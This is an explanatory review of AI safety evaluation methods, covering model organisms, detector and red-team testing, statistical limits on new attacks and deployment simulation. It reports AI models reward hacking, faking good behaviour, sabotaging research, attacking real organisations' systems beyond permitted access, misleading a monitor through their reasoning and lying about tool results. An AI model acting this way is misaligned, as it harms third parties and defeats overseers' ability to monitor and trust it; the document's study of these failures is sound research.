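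How the organisms were built also changed which tools were worth using. On the easiest organisms, tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 points on organisms trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on demonstrations. On the hardest organisms, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest organisms would have recommended activation tools that lower the success rate on others.

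The tool that did best overall has the organism continue many pieces of plain text, outside the chat format. It found the behaviour 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest organisms, which had learned it from plain documents. The gains were modest on organisms trained on conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger training against confessing. Much of the tool's success therefore seems to depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The organisms trained on conversations had also seen an equal number of ordinary conversations, which may have weakened the traces of the planted behaviour.

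Testing on a variety of models trained to misbehave helps most when the models were built in different ways. This can reveal that a tool works on only one kind of model, but it can't show which kind a real fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind that is, and they recommend testing on many kinds. Their main results are also limited to a single base model.

The choice of base model could matter a great deal for detectors that read activations. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies models that begin to misbehave widely after training on one narrow kind of harmful material. Different versions of this training led to the same direction in the activations, which suggests that one detector might catch several of the resulting models. But *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports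 that such directions didn't carry over between model families. In all six transfers it tested, the direction taken from another family had a large effect on behaviour, but random directions had about as large an effect. Within a single model, the directions passed the comparison with random ones, although one result was borderline.

Researchers' sense of what is realistic may not help much either. In a survey conducted before the first of these effects became widely known, experts failed to predict what narrow harmful training would do.

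### Faults that nobody planted

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking produced a fault that was partly natural. According to the company's summary, quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, researchers gave a model hints about how to reward hack, then trained it on some of the coding tasks Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same point in training, it also began to sabotage research, fake good behaviour and consider malicious goals, none of which they had trained it to do. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable removed these wider effects, though it still learned to cheat.

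The hints were artificial, but the tasks were real and the wider misbehaviour appeared by itself, so the study is better evidence about how misalignment could arise than a model trained directly on sabotage. It doesn't show how often a model would discover the cheating without hints. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the study at the UK AI Security Institute, with training outside a company's production systems. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same effect, as the title suggests.

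In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that nobody had planted. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for more and found no others as serious.

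Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had previously tested its audit on three models built to commit sabotage and two harmless ones. A human auditor told them apart, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each of the three and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. But those saboteurs did not try to hide. The models in the incidents were trying to complete their assigned exercise and were willing to harm others in the process, in circumstances that no audit had included.

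The incidents also support Smith and colleagues' warning that natural cases can be as hard to label as artificial ones. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence against this, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs.

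It reached this view partly by rerunning moments from the incidents with altered evidence, which can separate competing explanations. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company. In reruns it acted against the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed the business had existed for years only lowered this to 67 per cent. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A direct message to the model forbidding access reduced it to zero. This model's behaviour apparently depended on whether it believed it had permission. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, kept attacking as the evidence of real harm grew, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

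Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behaviour from scratch in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The ordering of the models is more informative than the rates because the auditing program was trying to provoke harm, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact ordering too.

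Another Anthropic simulation used a simplified version of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error from 26 to 52 per cent. None of the eight ordinary models did. This result supports the claim that reward hacking can lead to this sort of attack, but it doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the real incidents, for which Anthropic found no single root cause. Mythos 5 had attacked real systems but never carried out the attack in this simulation, so the simulation must have left out something that mattered in its own incident.

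Transcripts of real incidents can also serve as a small reference set for detectors. Anthropic ran them through a monitor designed mainly to catch sabotage. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Removing that reasoning raised the share to about 50 per cent. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can test their own detectors on it. But the four incidents comprise only seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, and a detector that caught all seven could still miss a fault that appears in other kinds of work.

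## Testing against attacks not yet seen

Testers can't collect a sample of next year's attacks. Attackers who find one route blocked look for another, so a new defence changes the attacks it will face. Testers therefore need a substitute, such as a family of known attacks left out of the defence's training, the most recent month of a log, a hired attacker, or a statistical extrapolation. Each substitute relies on an assumption about how future attacks will relate to present ones.

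### Leaving out a family of attacks

In a held-out-family test, the tester trains a detector or defence on every known family of attacks except one, tests it on the missing family, and repeats this for each family. The tester assumes that the next new family will differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses this design alongside an ordinary test, in which every type of attack on an agent appears in both the training and the test data. In this design, each of seven rounds leaves out one family of attacks entirely, along with the harmless sessions from the machines on which those attacks ran. If those sessions were kept, a detector could do well just by recognising the machines.

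Unseen attack families are sometimes easy to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98 per cent of attacks from families it had never seen, with no false alarms. But there were only four families, all with the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. The detector may partly have learned to recognise that collection and flag everything else.

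*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts matter by leaving whole datasets out of training. The study combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items in all, and trained a simple classifier on a model's activations. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data both included items from every dataset, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. This means the chance of ranking a randomly chosen harmless prompt above a randomly chosen attack rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Across four models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

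Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well by learning each dataset's style. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 per cent of the time. Datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts also showed a large drop, so the one-sided datasets don't explain all of it. If a tester leaves out a type of attack but keeps other items from the same dataset, the classifier can still use these clues.

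A detector can also wrongly flag harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that scored above 0.98 on held-out data, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts about security that they took from outside sources. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate false alarms in ordinary use. Training on difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but many remained on the outside prompts.

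In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with alarm thresholds. A detector set to flag 5 per cent of the harmless prompts in a curated dataset flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of real chats, depending on the model whose activations it read. In their experiments, changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one attack family could also make it catch fewer of another. A developer who responds to a failed test by adding the missed family to the training data therefore has to retest all the others.

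A low score on unfamiliar data may only mean that the data are hard. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a detector scored 98.4 out of 100 on WildJailbreak's synthetic jailbreaks and 74.6 on real chats. The competing detector that did best on the real chats scored 78.9 on them and 96.4 on WildJailbreak. Comparing several detectors helps show whether a low score comes from a weakness in one detector or from the difficulty of the test.

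Even a careful held-out-family test has a small sample size, because the number of families matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks in each of six families and 40 per cent in the seventh. The average is 90.6 per cent, but no family's rate is within 8 percentage points of that. The next family might resemble the six or the seventh, and testing thousands more prompts from the same seven families would not make it clearer which one to expect.

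### Splitting by date

Splitting the data by date more closely matches the problem a developer faces. The tester trains on attacks recorded before a certain date and tests on later ones. This assumes that attacks will keep changing at about the same pace as they did in the recorded period.

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

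This probably understates how badly the detector did on new jailbreaks. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 listed on a website, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and attaching different harmful requests to them. Many later test items therefore reused jailbreaks that already existed in the first month. If only a fifth of the attacks in the last month were new and the detector missed none of the others, it missed more than a quarter of the new ones. The detector was also built on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so that model's training data may have included text about the 2023 jailbreaks. A strict date split has to apply to the underlying model's training data as well as the detector's.

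Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share of attacks it missed from about 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Retraining on human labels did no better. The method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's detector caught most of the next week's attacks, which could then be used to retrain it. It would fail if a completely different kind of attack appeared suddenly. For that case, Piet and colleagues built a second method that looks for prompts whose disguise also works with other harmful requests. It missed 4.1 per cent of attacks overall, more than the retrained detector, but caught some machine-optimised attacks that the retrained detector missed.

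They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. A date split measures how attacks changed under the defences of the time, and a new defence may make them change faster. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping a detector up to date gave it little protection against programs trained to evade it.

### Attackers who study the defence

A tester can find out how attackers will respond to a defence by hiring people to attack it. This assumes the hired attackers are at least as capable and persistent as the real ones will be.

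*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs. The researchers instead chose an attack method to suit each defence and let it improve over many attempts. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The failure rate of one model trained to resist injections rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

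The table gives some of the results for prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template from the AgentDojo benchmark. The adaptive attack is a program that uses a language model to revise its earlier attempts, and it could make up to 800 attempts at each task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
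|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack showed that Spotlighting and PIGuard did help on that model, at least against an attacker limited to 800 attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both had perfect results against the fixed attack but clearly different results against the adaptive one. Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive results comes from the number of attempts, but successful adaptive attacks on Gemini typically needed only 13 to 46 attempts.

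The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded at every scenario, while the program succeeded at 69 per cent. Much of that difference comes from pooling many people's efforts, since the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded at 75 per cent.

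Most individual submissions failed, and only 1.1 per cent worked against MELON with a medium-effort version of GPT-5. These rates are a poor way to compare defences, because contestants won prizes for shortening attacks that already worked and so had a reason to resubmit them. The success rate per submission was higher with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models.

### Whether new attacks are made of old parts

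Future attacks would be much easier to prepare for if they only recombined known techniques. *The Attacker Moves Second* offers a little evidence that they might. The researchers looked over what the automated search had tried and did not notice any completely new strategy. However, they describe this as an impression at a glance. The search also got its ideas from a language model, which is likely to produce familiar ones, so human attackers might be more inventive.

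Even if every future attack uses familiar techniques, testing them one by one will not cover the combinations. The 35 tactics that WildTeaming first listed can be combined two to seven at a time in about 8.7 million ways, not counting differences in wording. Several of the 12 defences had been trained on known attacks but failed against attacks that used familiar techniques.

A more informative test would separate new combinations from new techniques. The tester would train a defence on attacks that use either technique A or technique B, then test it on attacks that use both, and separately on attacks that use a technique absent from training. If the defence handles the combinations but not the new technique, its future success depends on how often attackers invent techniques rather than combine known ones.

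### How strong an attacker to assume

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes that attackers have plenty of computing power, as is standard in computer security. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the sense that good encryption is.

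As described earlier, the attacks found in the field are much weaker. Someone deciding whether to install a detector this year might reasonably care more about these weaker attacks. The researchers themselves say detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The disagreement depends largely on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose a defence reduces the success rate of each attempt from 10 to 1 per cent. A job applicant who submits one résumé becomes a tenth as likely to succeed, but an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts would still be very likely to succeed at least once. Many attackers can practise privately by opening an account with the same service, so the company might see only the attack that finally works. Others can then copy that attack without any skill.

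The search program could also see some detectors' confidence scores, which an attacker can use to judge whether an attempt is getting closer to success. A company that keeps these scores private faces a somewhat weaker attacker. But the automated attack succeeded against one version of MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with it, so secrecy provided only modest protection.

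An unlimited attacker is therefore the right standard for judging whether a defence is secure, or for testing a system where a single successful attack would be disastrous. It doesn't suit estimates of how much harm a defence will prevent next month, because a defence that stops nearly all of today's attacks would count as worthless. A tester can serve both purposes by reporting the attack success rate after one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with what the attacker could see. Readers can then use the figure for the attacker most like those they expect.

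### Fixed attacks that lose their force

Fixed sets of attacks are still popular because they need few resources to run and give every system the same test. They become less useful as developers train new models to resist published attacks, and their results can be hard to interpret. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, first as plain requests and then rewritten using 11 known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. But three of the models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe replies less often to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

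Nearly all of the overall rise in unsafe replies came from the three smaller models, where the rise was about 21 percentage points. If every model counts equally, the average change in the five larger ones was (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or about −0.5 points.

The larger models may really be robust to these attacks, perhaps because they recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, or they may not understand the rewritten request. Maple and colleagues mention both explanations and say they can't tell from their results which is right. A tester could find out by putting harmless requests into the same disguises. A model that refuses these is reacting to the disguise, and one that gives an irrelevant answer has not understood the request. A model that answers them properly but refuses the harmful versions has probably recognised the harm. Only the ability to recognise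 harm in a disguised request is likely to help much against a disguise nobody has used before.

The age of the attacks is another possible explanation. Some were several years old, and Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates. They suggest that newer models may be less susceptible, but also point to differences in how researchers define and judge success. Sorting the results by whether an attack appeared before or after each model's training would show whether age matters.

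The automated judge could also have caused the pattern. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of the benchmark's replies, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65 per cent. Its accuracy on the benchmark must therefore have been different, and nobody knows whether it also differed between plain requests and jailbreaks.

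Other judges make similar errors. *JailMeter* (2026) found that only 53 per cent of the replies that one widely used judging method flagged were successful jailbreaks. To rule out judge error, people would have to read a random sample of the three models' replies from both conditions.

The choice of requests probably made a fall in the rate of unsafe replies more likely. The researchers kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in a preliminary trial. This selects plain requests that already work, so a jailbreak has less to add. The results by subject fit this explanation. The rate of unsafe replies rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for violent crime but fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent for sexual content, which had the highest rate for plain requests. Selection alone doesn't explain why only three models improved. A rerun with unselected requests would show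 how much selection contributed. Chance may also have contributed, since a rate of 11 per cent measured on 264 requests has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

A model can be vulnerable to some jailbreaks even if jailbreaks succeed less often on average than plain requests. Suppose plain requests succeed 15 per cent of the time, nine jailbreak methods each succeed 5 per cent of the time, and two others each succeed 40 per cent of the time. The average over the 11 methods is 11.4 per cent, so the model appears to do better under attack. But an attacker who knows which methods work will use one of those two and succeed 40 per cent of the time.

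Successive versions of a fixed test are also hard to compare. The previous version of this benchmark to report results found a rise of 19.8 points, while the new one found a rise of 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller rise does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. To measure ageing, a tester would have to run the old and new attacks on the same models with the same judge.

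### The chance that the next attack is new

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, is

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of items so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a tester has recorded 1,000 attacks and 30 types have appeared only once, the chance that the next attack is of a new type is about 30/1,000, or 3 per cent.

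The reasoning resembles that of a held-out-family test. If we remove one attack from the collection, the other 999 will lack its type only if that type occurred once. Repeating this for every attack finds 30 that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. More formally, a type that makes up a share p of all attacks has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n attacks. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the type is missing from n − 1 attacks and then appears in the next. Adding this over all types gives the expected chance that the next attack is of a new type. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate when n is large.

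With 1,000 attacks, the guarantee is weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that holds whatever the true mix of types. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, this is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a chance above 19 per cent. The actual error will usually be much smaller. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take roughly 260,000 attacks.

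The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by shared words counts paraphrases as separate types, which raises the estimate. The same 1,000 attacks might contain 30 techniques seen once and 400 wordings seen once, giving estimates of 3 and 40 per cent. Both estimates can be right, since new wordings are more common than new techniques.

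Copying has the opposite effect. If every new type of attack arrived in a batch of ten copies, no type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero no matter how many new types were arriving. This is a serious problem for web injections, most of which are copies. The tester should count each batch once.

When a tester has seen no successful attacks at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

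p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 attacks without a success, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That limit still allows up to 3,000 successes in a million attacks.

In practice, developers test for a while, look at the result and decide whether to continue, rather than fixing n in advance. A developer who calculates a 95 per cent limit after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure not seen before. This limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.

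In a simplified version of the method, a developer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 1 per cent. Each test without a new failure multiplies the stake by 1.01, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.01. If the chance is exactly 1 per cent, the bet is fair, since 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. A fair bet has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so if the stake reaches £20, the developer can reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence. With no new failures, this takes 302 tests, about the same as under the rule of three.

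Early tests tend to uncover many new failures, which would wipe out the stake. Li and colleagues therefore average over bets that start at different times and use different stakes. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than both an unadjusted Good–Turing limit and one adjusted for repeated looks.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. If a model complies with a harmful request only once in 10,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly not reveal the weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to forecast failures across far more queries than they had tested. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that sending the query once produces the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest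 of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying that factor twice more gives an exponent of about 2.7 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.8 for the one-in-100,000 query. The model would comply with the last of these about one time in 60, although the riskiest query in a test of 1,000 would probably have looked safe.

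Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024 and queries written by another model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low 72 per cent of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could still learn from such a forecast that a failure is likely to appear after release.

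To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, which is only a proxy for useful help. Later methods can measure rare failures on a single query with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards the harmful behaviour and then corrects for the steering. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), its sampling method could provide estimates for use in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Better measurements would not remove the main assumption, that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution.

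### When attackers change course

The Good–Turing estimate, the rule of three and the forecasts of rare behaviour all rely on the assumption that future attacks will come from the same source as past ones. That may be reasonable for failures that ordinary users trigger by accident, but it fails once attackers react to what the developer does.

Suppose the developer of the company mail agent records 1,000 attacks, estimates a 3 per cent chance that the next will be of a new type, and blocks every type seen so far. About 970 of the next 1,000 attackers would have used a blocked type. If half of them notice the block and try something new, the share of attacks that are of a new type rises from 3 to about 52 per cent. The original estimate was correct before the blocking, but the developer used it to justify the blocking, which made it wrong by leading attackers to switch.

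The rule of three can fail just as badly. If the agent has withstood 1,000 attacks, the rule puts the attack success rate below 0.3 per cent. But someone could then practise on a private copy of the agent until an attack works, and publish that attack. If it makes up a fifth of the next month's attacks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the overall success rate will be at least 16 per cent, more than 50 times the supposed limit. Withstanding 10,000 old attacks instead of 1,000 would have lowered the limit and made the error larger.

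Jones and colleagues say that their misuse forecasts concern attackers who do not adapt. Each query was written without knowledge of how the others had fared. An attacker who learns from each reply may find a query that works in far fewer attempts than the forecast gives for random queries.

Like the reweighting described earlier, an extension of Li and colleagues' method can account for a difference between test tasks and real ones if the tester knows what the difference is. But the tester usually doesn't know how attackers will change, because that is what they are trying to predict.

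The developer can still use the estimates to detect a change in the source of attacks. If March's attacks implied a 3 per cent chance that an attack would be of a new type, and 12 per cent of the first 1,000 attacks in April are of new types, the difference is far too large to be chance. The source has changed, and the limits calculated in March no longer apply.

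## Comparing forecasts with behaviour after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can check whether the tests correctly predicted its behaviour, but only if the developer wrote down a forecast and measures the outcome in the same way. OpenAI built a testing method called deployment simulation around this check. It uses conversations people had with the previous model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave.

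### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the procedure for measuring each one, and record how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
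5. After release, apply the frozen procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The measuring procedure is a set of instructions for a grading model, which labels only the last reply. If the developer changed the instructions after release, the measured rates could change even if the model's behaviour didn't. Keeping the instructions fixed prevents this, but it doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented facts in both the simulation and real use, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast can still look perfect.

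Changes to the simulation can also invalidate the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, says the simulation had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts for OpenAI to check those forecasts fairly.

The main study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 were types of unacceptable content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were types of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

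The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### Better on direction than on rates

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The existing test covers nine types of unacceptable content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases (92 per cent), and the existing test in seven (54 per cent).

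The sample of 13 cases is small. The methods differed in five of them, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, for which the existing test had recorded no failures by any of the models and so could not show a change. Without the extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the existing test in seven. If we include the cases in which the rate hardly changed, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the existing test in 16.

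Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist.

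Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat that assumption, but overall it did not. They scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the observed count. Although the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
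|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Under the researchers' scoring rule, its poor forecast for fabricated facts offset that success, and its forecast for calculator hacking left it with a worse score than the forecast it was compared with. The other 17 categories made little difference to the total.

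A copying error shows how much the result depended on single categories. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less predictive than they were. Correcting this number turned the simulation's small average lead over the old rates into a small deficit, though neither difference was statistically significant.

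The researchers think part of the problem is a fixed bias in the simulation. For harassment, it gave a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were too low, so their ratio is more useful than either one. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by that ratio gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than the original forecast of 36.5. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI therefore forecasts changes by comparing one simulation with another.

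A fixed bias does the most harm in categories whose rates change little. The simulation had a smaller error than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast from the simulation was 17 cases per million replies, and the actual rate was about 352 per million. A forecast that simply assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been 110 per million, about a third of the actual rate.

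A forecast like this can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

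r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations. The second is the error from the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same in both rates.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck and may be far off for the next model.

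For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Using old conversations never changed a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from the live product's, and they have since fixed this.

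A later check suggests that the simulation is now usually close. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for unacceptable content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, although several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. A low median also doesn't rule out another error as large as the one for calculator hacking.

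Sampling conversations from the last few weeks, rather than several months, might also reduce the error from old conversations. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

The simulation did better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later ran the search on a simulation of that release. A search needs only a few clear examples, so it can succeed even when the estimated rate is inaccurate.

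A search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no such behaviour occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000, assuming their search always catches anything that appears ten times in the sample. So far, the only evidence that the search is this sensitive is one retrospective case in which it found a fairly common behaviour.

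### Whether the simulation passes as real

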